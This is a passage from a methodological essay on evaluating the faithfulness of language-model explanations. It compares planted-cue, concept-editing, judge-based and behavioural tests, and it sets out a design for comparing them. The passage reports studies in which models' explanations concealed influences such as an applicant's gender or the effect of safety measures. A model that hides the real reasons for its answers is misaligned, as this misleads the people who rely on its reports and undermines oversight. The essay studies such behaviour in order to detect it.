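Where the answer did change, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the reasoning of their original models made observers 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate. In one example, two patients differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes, and Olmo3-7B answered "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. Its reasoning about the first patient had discounted genetic risk in favour of glucose, so all three observers predicted "no" again. Explanations can therefore score well on the prediction test overall and still fail in the kind of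 case that planted-cue tests examine. Reporting the prediction results separately for changed and unchanged answers would reveal this.

### Editing realistic details

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, take an approach between planted cues and unedited records. They start with an existing question and have an LLM identify the concepts in it, such as a job applicant's age, gender and skills. The LLM then changes or removes one concept at a time while leaving the rest of the question alone. For each concept, Matton and colleagues estimate two quantities:

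- **Effect:** how much changing the concept shifts the probabilities of the model's answers
- **Implied effect:** how often the model's explanations indicate that the concept influenced the answer

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across the concepts. The method resembles the Correlational Counterfactual Test, but it makes meaningful changes to the content instead of inserting words, and it uses an LLM to detect when an explanation cites a concept.

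In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. None of the explanations cited gender. On questions about social bias, the researchers also found that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, they found misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answers.

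The narrow-spread problem can arise within a single question. A question may contain only a few concepts, and if they all have similar effects, the correlation is a poor measure of the explanation's faithfulness. Matton and colleagues reduce the noise with a statistical model that pools information across questions and assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size throughout a dataset. This makes the average for a dataset more reliable, but it may pull the estimate for an unusual question too far towards that average.

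Realistic concepts can still form unrealistic combinations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the method to breast cancer records, and some of the edited patients were medically inconsistent. Real records avoid this problem, but two real patients often differ in more than one respect, which makes it harder to tell which difference changed the answer.

### Word matching without a planted word

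Word matching is hard to use on ordinary text because nobody has inserted a word to look for. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, trains a simple linear classifier on the same task and uses its weights to choose the words. In a film review, the classifier might treat "masterpiece" as evidence for a positive label and "boring" as evidence against it. A program then checks which of these words appear in the LLM's explanation.

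Patil applied this to more than 100,000 explanations by DeepSeek-R1 for film reviews, news articles and short descriptions of things such as companies and albums. Compared with explanations of incorrect labels, explanations of correct labels mentioned more of the words that supported the linear classifier's label and fewer of the words that contradicted it.

The pattern Patil found is what we would expect if the LLM accurately reported the words that misled it, so it doesn't show that the explanations of incorrect labels were less faithful. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 labels a negative review positive because of the word "masterpiece", while the linear classifier correctly labels it negative. A faithful explanation would cite "masterpiece", which counts as contradicting evidence because it points away from the linear classifier's label.

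Patil acknowledges that the method measures overlap with outside evidence rather than faithfulness to the LLM's own reasoning. A check on the news articles suggests that the two can differ considerably. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8% after the linear classifier's strongest supporting words were removed, compared with 85.4% after random words were removed. Either the LLM didn't rely much on those words or the rest of the article was enough without them. Agreement between Patil's check and an LLM judge on ordinary reviews would therefore not be comparable with agreement between the same judge and a search for a planted hint. Patil's check looks for words that influenced a different classifier, while the hint search looks for something known to have changed the LLM's own answer.

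### Ordinary text also changes

Naturalistic datasets can also differ from one another. In 2022, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues evaluated eight attribution methods on six text classification tasks to see how they perform when a classifier's training and test texts come from different periods. They found that the shift in time made some methods score as more faithful and others as less faithful. The ranking of explanation methods can therefore change between two sets of ordinary texts, without planted cues or adversarial edits. If agreement differs between a new adversarial dataset and an old collection of reviews, the age of the reviews might be part of the reason.

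## When two tests disagree, how can one tell which to trust?

Chan and colleagues used four methods to explain a small neural network's classification of the review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", then ranked the explanations with two tests. One of the methods, word omission, scores each word by how much the classifier's confidence falls when the word is deleted. The sufficiency test ranked word omission first and LIME last. The two methods swapped places under the other test, which counts how many of the top-ranked words must be deleted before the label flips.

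Two tests may disagree because at least one of them measures badly, in which case we need to find out which. The other possibility is that they measure different things. In that case, better measurement would not remove the conflict, and the user would have to decide which thing matters.

### Can a test tell an explanation from random numbers?

Chan and colleagues took the conflict as a reason to grade the tests themselves. Their grade is called diagnosticity. If u and v are two explanations of the same output, then

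diagnosticity = P(the test scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Estimating this takes pairs in which we already know which explanation is more faithful, and that is exactly what the tests disagree about. Chan and colleagues got around the problem by making v worthless. It gives every word a random score between 0 and 1, without consulting the classifier. The other explanation, u, comes from LIME, word omission, or one of several gradient methods. They drew 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers. The table gives the average diagnosticity and how many times each test had to run the classifier per text:

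| Test | BERT | CNN (an older network) | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (as a correlation) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Leave-one-out correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word flips the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

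Chan and colleagues concluded in 2022 that researchers should always use comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They based this on speed as much as accuracy, since the top three tests differ by at most 0.7 percentage points on the CNN.

The 8.1% in the last row is so low mostly because of ties. Deleting one word rarely flips the label, so both explanations usually score zero, and Chan and colleagues count a tie as a failure. If a tie counted as half a success, the test would score at most 54% on BERT. That is still poor, but it means the test is uninformative rather than systematically wrong.

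Ranking a real explanation above random numbers is an easy task, yet even the best tests failed to do so in about a quarter of the pairs. People use faithfulness tests to choose between methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, which probably differ from each other much less than either differs from random numbers.

A real explanation may not always be more faithful than a random one. Chan and colleagues prove that if the real explanation has more than a 95% chance of being the more faithful one, their estimate is off by less than 5 points. An error of nearly 5 points could still reorder the top three tests on BERT. The chance may also be lower than 95%. Basu and Chakraborty later found that, with deletion, gradient explanations of LLMs did worse than randomly selected words in half of the combinations of model and dataset.

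The comparison is also partly circular, as in *DocXEval*, because about a third of the pairs came from LIME and word omission, which work by removing words, as all six tests do.

Diagnosticity also gives limited help with the review about the cop story. On that dataset and classifier, sufficiency scored 71.5% and the label-flipping test 63.8%. If those rates applied to any pair of explanations and the tests' errors were independent, then sufficiency would be right in 59% of the cases in which the two tests disagreed:

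0.715 × 0.362 / (0.715 × 0.362 + 0.285 × 0.638) = 0.59

That is only slightly better than tossing a coin, and the true figure for two serious methods is probably lower.

Chan and colleagues suggest a better standard for future work, a classifier as simple as linear regression, where one can read the correct explanation from the weights. Planted shortcuts serve a similar purpose for larger networks.

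### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

Random numbers don't work for written explanations, because random text isn't an explanation at all. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found a cleverer way to produce an explanation that is fluent but unfaithful. They call the resulting measure causal diagnosticity. Here is how it works for the question "Is Rihanna a singer?":

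1. Edit one copy of a model so that it believes Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy so that it believes she is a lawyer. Both should now answer "no", for different reasons.
2. Write an explanation for each copy: "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer".
3. Use the faithfulness test to score both explanations on the first copy. The test succeeds if the "researcher" explanation scores higher. A tie counts as half a success, so random scoring would give 50%.

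The two explanations are equally fluent and equally false about the real Rihanna, and they support the same answer, so a test can't succeed here just by scoring the more plausible-sounding one higher.

In the main experiments, "editing" means putting the new fact in the prompt and telling the model to use it. Besides fact-checking, Zaman and Srivastava used analogies between cities and countries, questions about how many items in a list belong to a category, and questions that require several steps of reasoning.

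They evaluated six tests. CC-SHAP and simulatability were described earlier. The other four alter the model's reasoning and record how far its confidence in the answer falls. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, Adding Mistakes inserts an error, and Paraphrasing rewords it. A large fall counts as a sign of faithfulness, except for Paraphrasing, where it counts against the explanation. CC-SHAP appears twice in the table because it can assess both reasoning before an answer and explanations after it. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B, in percent:

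| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 82.8, 89.3 | 56.1, 81.0 | 63.0, 84.3 | 68.2, 58.5 |
| Early Answering | 75.6, 83.8 | 53.4, 85.9 | 56.6, 72.4 | 46.8, 43.5 |
| Adding Mistakes | 53.4, 42.7 | 59.0, 63.9 | 61.4, 57.9 | 54.2, 40.2 |
| Paraphrasing | 55.6, 52.5 | 53.5, 43.0 | 42.5, 38.5 | 44.8, 52.5 |
| CC-SHAP (reasoning) | 55.9, 59.8 | 31.8, 93.9 | 53.9, 50.6 | 44.2, 48.8 |
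| CC-SHAP (after the answer) | 55.4, 54.0 | 34.5, 89.8 | 55.1, 46.6 | 43.8, 65.8 |
| Simulatability | 50.1, 50.7 | 50.1, 50.1 | 49.9, 50.0 | 50.2, 51.2 |

Filler Tokens did best overall and was the only test to score significantly above 50% on every task with both models. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the analogy results are unreliable. They checked their edits by measuring whether the edited model predicted the supposedly faithful explanation better than the other one. For analogies, it did so in fewer than half of the pairs, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. Without analogies, Filler Tokens averages 74%, Early Answering 63%, and the other tests between 48% and 53%.

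In an earlier version of the paper, from February 2025, Zaman and Srivastava reported that all the tests often failed to beat chance. Those results were much worse than the later ones, partly because they counted ties as failures. Simulatability, for example, scored 1.3% on fact-checking with Qwen in February and 50.1% in the version published in November. This test has trouble with pairs like the Rihanna example, where both explanations reveal that the answer is "no" and an observer can predict it equally well from either.

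Ties can't explain why Filler Tokens rose from 28.0% to 89.3% on fact-checking with Gemma, because changes in confidence are seldom exactly equal. The later version notes that it matters a great deal whether a test counts only falls in confidence or changes in either direction. A different choice here may explain the jump, and such details of scoring can determine whether a test looks excellent or worse than useless.

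### Why did Filler Tokens do well?

Filler Tokens compares the model's confidence before and after dots replace the explanation. In the Rihanna example, the dots are the same for both explanations, or differ only in number, so the model's confidence after the replacement is practically the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. The test therefore succeeds whenever the model is more certain of "no" when it reads the "researcher" explanation than when it reads the "lawyer" explanation.

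That is reasonable to measure, but the setup makes it easy. In the prompt, Rihanna is a researcher, so the unfaithful explanation contradicts information the model was given. An ordinary unfaithful explanation, such as one that cites a loan applicant's debts and leaves out religion, does not have to contradict anything in the prompt.

Two further experiments suggest caution. When Zaman and Srivastava edited Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, Filler Tokens' score fell from 82.8% to 49.8% on fact-checking and from 63.0% to 49.6% on counting, but rose from 56.1% to 76.8% on analogies. Bad edits may explain the fall on fact-checking, where this way of editing worked much less well. But it worked better on counting, and the score there still fell to chance.

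Filler Tokens' scores also varied with model size. On analogies, it scored 93.4% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had been trained to follow instructions, 35.8% with the 32-billion version and 21.8% with the 72-billion version. On counting, its scores with the same three models were 66.3%, 94.2% and 90.3%. A test's diagnosticity on one model therefore seems to be weak evidence of its diagnosticity on another.

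### Do the scores hold for explanations that models write?

All the results so far use synthetic explanations, which spell out the edited fact. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the experiment with explanations that Qwen wrote itself. These are averages over the four tasks:

| Test | Synthetic explanations | Qwen's own explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Early Answering | 58.1% | 52.2% |
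| Adding Mistakes | 57.0% | 47.7% |
| Simulatability | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Paraphrasing | 49.1% | 57.8% |
| CC-SHAP (after the answer) | 47.2% | 48.7% |
| CC-SHAP (reasoning) | 46.5% | 49.6% |

The test that did best on synthetic explanations did no better than chance on Qwen's own, while Paraphrasing moved from fifth place to first. Zaman and Srivastava report that the differences between the two kinds of explanation are not statistically significant, and they consider synthetic explanations a strong alternative because they are easy to produce and consistent. I find that hard to accept for Filler Tokens, whose score fell from 82.8% to 48.5% on fact-checking.

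The scores may have fallen because some pairs gave even a perfect test nothing to detect. Qwen's explanations often failed to mention the edited fact, so in some pairs neither explanation may have been more faithful than the other. But Zaman and Srivastava observed these omissions for analogies and counting, while the largest fall was on fact-checking. Such pairs alone could lower a score from 83% to 50% only if nearly every pair were uninformative.

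Causal diagnosticity also can't settle every disagreement, because it only works for tests that can score an explanation supplied to them. The Counterfactual Test changes the input and examines the new explanation the model writes, so it can't score the prepared pair. Planted-hint tests have the same limitation, so causal diagnosticity can't settle the disagreement between word matching and LLM judges.

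### A measure that ranked two models the wrong way round

Another way to check a test is to see whether it agrees with a result researchers already trust. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) did this for several measures of whether a model's reasoning leads to its answer. They gave two models hard science questions with hints and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four LLM judges decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so a good measure should rank Qwen higher.

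Measures based on gradients did so, as did one based on how well an outside model could infer the answer from the reasoning. A measure of necessity did not. It hides the reasoning from the model at the moment of answering and calculates how much the probabilities of the answers change:

necessity = sum over answers of p(answer, with reasoning) × log(p(answer, with reasoning) / p(answer, without reasoning))

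A higher value on this measure should mean that the model depended more on its reasoning. DeepSeek scored significantly higher than Qwen. Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is biased and unreliable on its own.

It is also possible that the measure was right about necessity. Suppose that a model writes, "The hint says C, so I choose C", and gives C a probability of 95%. If we hide that sentence, the hint is still in the prompt, and the model may give C a probability of 90%. If we treat the other answers as one, necessity is only 0.02. It would have been 1.13 if the probability had dropped to 25%. In the first case, the model's explanation is honest, but the model didn't need to write it down to reach the answer. Jia and colleagues describe necessity as logically independent of the other properties they measure, so a model can acknowledge hints more often and still score lower on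 necessity.

The comparison also covers only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. The statistical significance shows that the models differ on the measure, but it doesn't show that the measure tracks faithfulness. The standard of comparison is itself a faithfulness test that relies on an LLM judge, so it is open to the same doubts as other LLM judges.

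Jia and colleagues have better evidence of error in a related measure, which hides the prompt instead of the reasoning. On a model trained to repair computer code, the measure rose and fell irregularly with the model's certainty about its answer, although nothing in the definition of faithfulness implies that it should.

### When both tests are right

Shanklin and colleagues give a small example in which measurement error is impossible. A model has four input features, all present, and its score is 20. Its score for every other relevant combination of features is known exactly, so there is nothing to estimate. They compare three attributions of the same output and use the two highest-scoring features as the rationale:

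| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution scores best on each test. The one that perfectly predicts the effect of removing single features scores worst on the other two. Collecting more data or removing noise would not change these rankings.

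To show where such conflicts come from, Shanklin and colleagues break each test down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments. They rewrite eight tests in this form. Here are four of them, applied to text:

| Test | Comparison | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the rationale | How far the score falls | None (one comparison) |
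| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | How much of the score remains | None (one comparison) |
| Infidelity | The text after random changes | Squared error of the attribution's forecast | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The text without random sets of words | Actual fall, paired with the sum of the words' scores | Correlation |

Shanklin and colleagues separate three sources of disagreement. People may disagree about the concept itself, for example about whether a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation or only its behaviour. They may share the concept but make it precise in different ways. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use procedures with different measurement errors. Checking procedures against one another can expose these errors, but it can't show how to make the concept precise. Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the conflict among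 these tests comes from the second source, and that each way of making the concept precise has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation.

Their argument is persuasive for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which clearly measure different things. It is less clear that the argument holds for the choice of what replaces removed words, and they leave open whether that choice changes what is measured or only how accurately it is measured. If a user wants to know what the classifier would do without the word "Spielberg", deletion and infill are two imperfect ways to find out, and a conflict between them is a sign of error.

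### A rejected credit application

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate their approach with the US legal requirement that lenders give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors in the application.

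Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a letter with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If that figure was a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

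The letter is accurate about the factors' shares of the score, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should fix, and one purpose of the law is to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors. This is a reason against judging the letter by Shapley shares, but Shanklin and colleagues don't propose replacing them in every case with the effect of correcting single factors. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so a test based on single corrections would attribute the penalty to neither.

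The letter's purpose determines some choices. It explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with someone who only just qualified. The bank's researchers allow for this, but their example uses a profile well above average.

### Do tests of the same thing go together?

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They check whether tests of the same quality correlate (convergent validity) and whether tests of different qualities do not (divergent validity).

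In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to explanations of a language model's internal signals. Each explanation links a pattern in those signals to a concept, such as points of the compass. A faithfulness measure records how much the model's output changes when researchers disturb the pattern. A readability measure estimates whether people could recognise the concept.

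One faithfulness measure failed the initial reliability check, which required a value of at least 0.9 for consistency across different samples of text. The remaining faithfulness measures correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average, compared with 0.0 to 0.3 between faithfulness and readability. This is the pattern one would hope for, because it means the faithfulness measures have something in common beyond giving readable concepts high scores.

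The correlation of 0.5 may come partly from shared procedures, as with the tests in *DocXEval* that used the same placeholders. Li and colleagues found that measures agreed more when they disturbed the signals in the same way or compared the outputs in the same way. In addition, the main results come from a very small model, with 70 million parameters.

Basu and Chakraborty found that their win rates for explanations of text classifiers had almost no correlation with human rationales. This is evidence of divergent validity, because it suggests that their test doesn't simply reward plausibility. But low correlation with plausibility is not enough on its own, since random scores would have it too.

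### Error or a difference of meaning?

Reliability gives us a way to estimate how much of a disagreement is noise. If two tests have random, independent errors, a standard formula in measurement theory estimates what their correlation would be without them:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.3. If each has a reliability of 0.4, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.75, and most of the disagreement is noise. If each has a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation is only 0.33, so the tests must differ in what they measure or have systematic errors. Few studies of faithfulness tests report the reliabilities needed for this calculation. Without them, a low correlation could have either explanation.

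A researcher can expose systematic errors in a test by changing something that should make no difference. Filler Tokens, for example, should give the same result whether it uses one set of dots for the whole explanation or one for every character. Zaman and Srivastava found that using a single set raised diagnosticity on most tasks and reduced the differences between the two models on three of the four. Cutting the reasoning at a sensible place instead of mid-sentence also changed the results of Early Answering, and both findings suggest measurement error.

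A known answer can also reveal that a test is wrong, provided that it concerns the property the test is meant to measure. In the review "Enjoyable and never dull", "enjoyable" is enough for a positive label, so a sufficiency test is not wrong to score it above "never". But if the test gave a good score to a rationale that we knew was not enough, it would be wrong, and we could not explain the score by saying that the test measures something else.

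If two tests disagree because they define faithfulness differently, they should disagree in predictable places. For example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't conflict on a classifier that only adds up word weights, so a conflict there must come from a mistake in measuring at least one of them. Similarly, if word matching and a strict judge differ only in what they count as faithful, they should disagree only about explanations that mention a hint without admitting dependence on it.

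The predicted difference seems to be real for planted hints. In their separate study of hints, Zaman and Srivastava took explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint and replaced each one with three dots. They counted an explanation as faithful if the answer changed. With this and other tests, many of the failed explanations passed, more than half for some models.

These results don't contradict each other, because Filler Tokens checks whether the model used what it wrote, while the hint test checks whether what it wrote names the hint. Someone who wants to know whether the written reasoning mattered can rely on Filler Tokens, as far as its accuracy allows. Someone looking for hidden influences needs the hint test, even after a pass on Filler Tokens.

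## How should a comparison of faithfulness tests be designed?

A sound comparison runs the same tests on ordinary and altered versions of the same texts. In the example here, an LLM labels film reviews positive or negative, explains each label in a few sentences, and quotes the passage that mattered most. It labels this review positive: "The acting is warm, but the plot drags. My brother loved it." Without the last sentence, it labels the review negative. The review and all numbers in this example are invented.

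### Step 1: State what each test checks

| Test | An explanation passes if | What the test takes it to claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical check | it names the person whose opinion the review reports ("brother") | The remark was in the review |
| Judge-based check | an LLM judge finds that it gives the remark as a reason | The remark affected the label |
| Behavioural test | deleting the quoted passage changes the label | The label depended on the quoted passage |

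Suppose the explanation quotes "The acting is warm" and doesn't mention the brother. It fails the first two tests but passes the third if deleting those words turns the label negative. In that case, the tests disagree even though each result is correct.

Researchers should therefore write down which disagreements they expect before running the tests. An explanation that passes the judge should also pass the lexical check, unless it uses a paraphrase such as "a family member". Many disagreements without such a paraphrase would suggest that the word list or the judge is faulty. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing such choices and the reasons for them. Their framework covers only attributions and rationales, but what a written explanation claims is at least as open to interpretation.

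### Step 2: Change only the data

The classifier, the explanation method, the prompts and the pass marks should stay the same for every type of data. Setting the pass mark at a percentile of each dataset's scores would hide differences between datasets, because it pushes the pass rate towards the same value in all of them.

The choice of prompt matters just as much. When Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompts with GPT-2 on sentence pairs, its gradient explanations had win rates of 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% against random words. GPT-2 was only guessing on this task, so a capable classifier may vary less. Still, a comparison that changed both the prompt and the data could not separate their effects.

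LLMs can also give different answers to the same input. Running each text several times is a safer way to handle this variation than lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it unless the low temperature is the object of study, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make average scores less precise. In Miller's example with right-or-wrong answers, running every question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times reduces the variance by half.

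### Step 3: Build matched sets

The lexical check and the judge both need something to look for, which ordinary reviews don't usually supply. One solution is to collect reviews that already contain a favourable remark by someone other than the reviewer, and to make three altered versions of each:

| Version | Last sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | "My brother loved it." |
| Fluent cue | "A friend of mine loved it." |
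| Artificial cue | "friend_verdict = positive" |
| No remark | (deleted) |

The rest of the review is identical, so its topic, length and wording cannot explain a difference in agreement. Comparing the original to the fluent cue shows what changes when a researcher writes the remark, and comparing the two cues shows what changes when the same information looks out of place. The version without a remark is the baseline for deciding whether each remark influenced the label.

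Results from this design apply only to reviews that report someone else's opinion. The original remarks will also vary in strength, while the planted ones are all the same.

A control experiment by Basu and Chakraborty shows why matching texts across languages matters. The win rate of GPT-2's explanations was 36.6 points higher in German than in French on reviews written in each language, but 3.5 points lower on translations of the same 200 English sentences.

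### Step 4: Include controls

The first control is to run the version without a remark twice, since any change of label between the two runs is noise. If adding a remark turns 5% of labels positive, but 1% turn positive on a rerun, about a fifth of the apparently influenced cases would have occurred anyway. Explanations that omit the remark may be correct in those cases, but the judge would fail them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

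Labels that change in the opposite direction from the cue are also informative. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) separates cases where a cue influenced the model, had no effect, or "backfired" and moved the model away from the suggested answer. In the review example, if a favourable remark turns a label negative, the change is probably noise, though it could be a real reaction against the remark.

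Reviews whose label stayed the same are a second control. If the label doesn't change without the brother's opinion, an explanation that the opinion decided the label is probably wrong, though the opinion may still have made the classifier more confident.

Researchers can use random explanations to measure how easy each test is to pass. For the two tests that use the text, they can swap in an explanation of another review with the same label. For the behavioural test, they can delete a random passage of the same length as the quoted one, much as ICE compares selected words with random ones.

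Each test needs some cases where researchers already know whether the explanation is faithful. For example, a review could be a neutral plot summary with one opinion at the end, "My brother loved it". Researchers can check that the label changes when "loved" becomes "hated", then write explanations that give the remark as the reason for the label, mention the brother in passing, or leave him out. Dembinsky and colleagues note that constructed data can test fidelity to the model only if they are built so that just one rationale is possible.

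When a comparison uses test cases with known answers, those answers must not come from intuition. Basu and Chakraborty checked their two ways of altering text on four cases in which an explanation picked out "a" instead of words like "gorgeous", and both methods gave a win rate of 0%. They treat the outcome in these cases as verifiable, but it rests on the belief that "a" cannot matter to the classifier. That belief is a judgement of plausibility, and real classifiers have relied on less plausible features.

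### Step 5: Plan the sample

The number of reviews needed depends on how often the remark changes the label:

inputs needed = influenced cases wanted / share of labels that the remark changes

If a remark changes 5% of labels, getting 200 influenced cases requires 200 / 0.05 = 4,000 reviews. With four versions of each review, the classifier must run 16,000 times, not counting repeats.

The share of answers that a hint changes can vary widely between hints. Zaman and Srivastava gave Llama-3.3-70B 500 science questions with different hints. A hint in the question's metadata changed 488 answers, while marking the suggested answer with black squares changed 6. At those rates, collecting 200 changed answers would take about 205 questions with the first hint and 16,700 with the second.

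A pilot study is therefore essential, but a small one gives only a rough estimate of how many reviews the full study needs. If a remark changes 10 labels in a pilot of 200 reviews, the 95% interval for the true share of labels changed is about 3% to 9%, so the full study might need anywhere from 2,200 to 7,300 reviews.

With 200 influenced cases for each of two data types, the study would probably detect a large difference in agreement between them, but not a small one. If each test passes about half of the explanations, a kappa of 0.64 from 200 cases would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.75. The study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.64 on one data type to 0.40 on the other, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a fall to 0.55.

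#### The bias from keeping only influenced cases

Influenced cases are not a random sample of reviews. A single remark is more likely to change the classifier's label for a mixed review than for a glowing one, so the selected explanations mostly concern labels the classifier was unsure about.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for the effect of such a filter. They studied a different one, which keeps only the questions a model answered correctly, but the algebra holds for any filter. Let A be 1 if two tests agree about an explanation and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if the remark influenced the label and 0 if not. Then

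agreement among influenced cases − agreement among all cases = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Suppose the tests agree on 70% of the influenced cases, which make up 5% of reviews, and on 90% of the rest. Overall agreement is 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 89%. The covariance between agreement and influence is 0.035 − 0.89 × 0.05 = −0.0095, and dividing it by 0.05 gives −0.19. Agreement measured only on influenced cases would therefore be 19 percentage points lower than agreement measured on all reviews.

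In Pan and Pan's main experiment, on arithmetic problems, keeping only correct answers raised the measured faithfulness of GLM-5.3 by 7.4 points. Differences in the number of operations per problem accounted for 43% of this increase, and the cause of the rest is unknown. The experiment shows that a filter can change measured faithfulness, but 7.4 points is not an estimate of the bias from keeping influenced cases.

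Pan and Pan recommend measuring every case where possible and always stating which cases a score covers. In the review example, researchers can run all three tests on all the reviews and report influenced and uninfluenced cases separately. They still need the influenced cases, because leaving out the remark is a serious omission only in those cases.

The filter also undoes some of the matching. If the fluent and artificial cues each influence 200 of the 4,000 reviews and the two effects are unrelated, only about 10 reviews will be in both groups. The real overlap should be larger, since both cues tend to change predictions for borderline reviews. Researchers should report how many reviews are in both groups and check whether the main result also holds for them.

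For influenced cases, the behavioural test also depends on how the cases were selected. If the explanation quotes the remark, deleting the quotation repeats the comparison that selected the case, so the explanation passes almost automatically. Fresh runs prevent chance label changes from counting twice, but they don't remove this dependence.

### Step 6: Have people read the explanations

At least two people should independently read each explanation in a sample and decide whether it gives the remark as a reason for the label, only mentions it, or leaves it out. They should not see the tests' results. Their instructions need examples of borderline wording. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, annotators disagreed about phrases such as "I had some concerns about including" the element in question, which some read as disclosure and others as evasion.

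Labelling every disagreement and only some of the agreements makes good use of limited time, because the disagreements show where at least one of the two text-based tests departs from human readers. The table applies this to 200 influenced cases with the fluent cue:

| Result | Explanations | Labelled | Give the remark as a reason | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 60 | 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Only lexical check passes | 50 | 50 | 8 | 1 |
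| Only judge passes | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Both fail | 80 | 20 | 1 | 4 |

Each labelled explanation is weighted by the number of explanations it represents. An estimated 18 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 1 × 4 = 73 explanations, or 36.5%, give the remark as a reason.

Without the weights, both tests would look worse than they are. The lexical check matches the human labels in 48 of the 100 labelled explanations but in an estimated 70.5% of all 200. The judge matches them in 86 of the 100 and an estimated 89.5% of all 200. However, large weights make the estimates sensitive to individual labels. Changing one label among the explanations that failed both tests would move the 36.5% figure by two percentage points.

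Human labels can also correct the judge's overall pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula from medical testing:

corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity is the share of true admissions that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of other explanations that it fails. In one of their examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and it passes 30% of explanations. The corrected rate is zero, because a judge with that specificity would pass 30% of explanations even if none deserved to pass.

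For that example, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 human labels would give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That interval is narrow partly because a rate cannot fall below zero, so I wouldn't treat 200 as a general target. The interval would be about 18 points wide with the same judge if the true rate were 50% and the 200 labels were split evenly between the two kinds of explanation.

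Each data type needs its own labels. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), LLM judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 1.09 for Gemma 3, where guessing would give 1. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could give high confidence that the worse model is better. A judge may likewise be more accurate on "friend_verdict" than on a passing reference to someone's brother, so labels from the artificial set could distort the results for the original reviews.

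These human labels can show whether the word list and the judge gave the right reading of each explanation, but not why the classifier chose its answer. A person can see that an explanation credits the brother's opinion, but has to rerun the classifier without that opinion to find out whether it affected the answer. Human labels therefore can't settle a disagreement between the judge and the behavioural test.

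### Step 7: Report each data type separately

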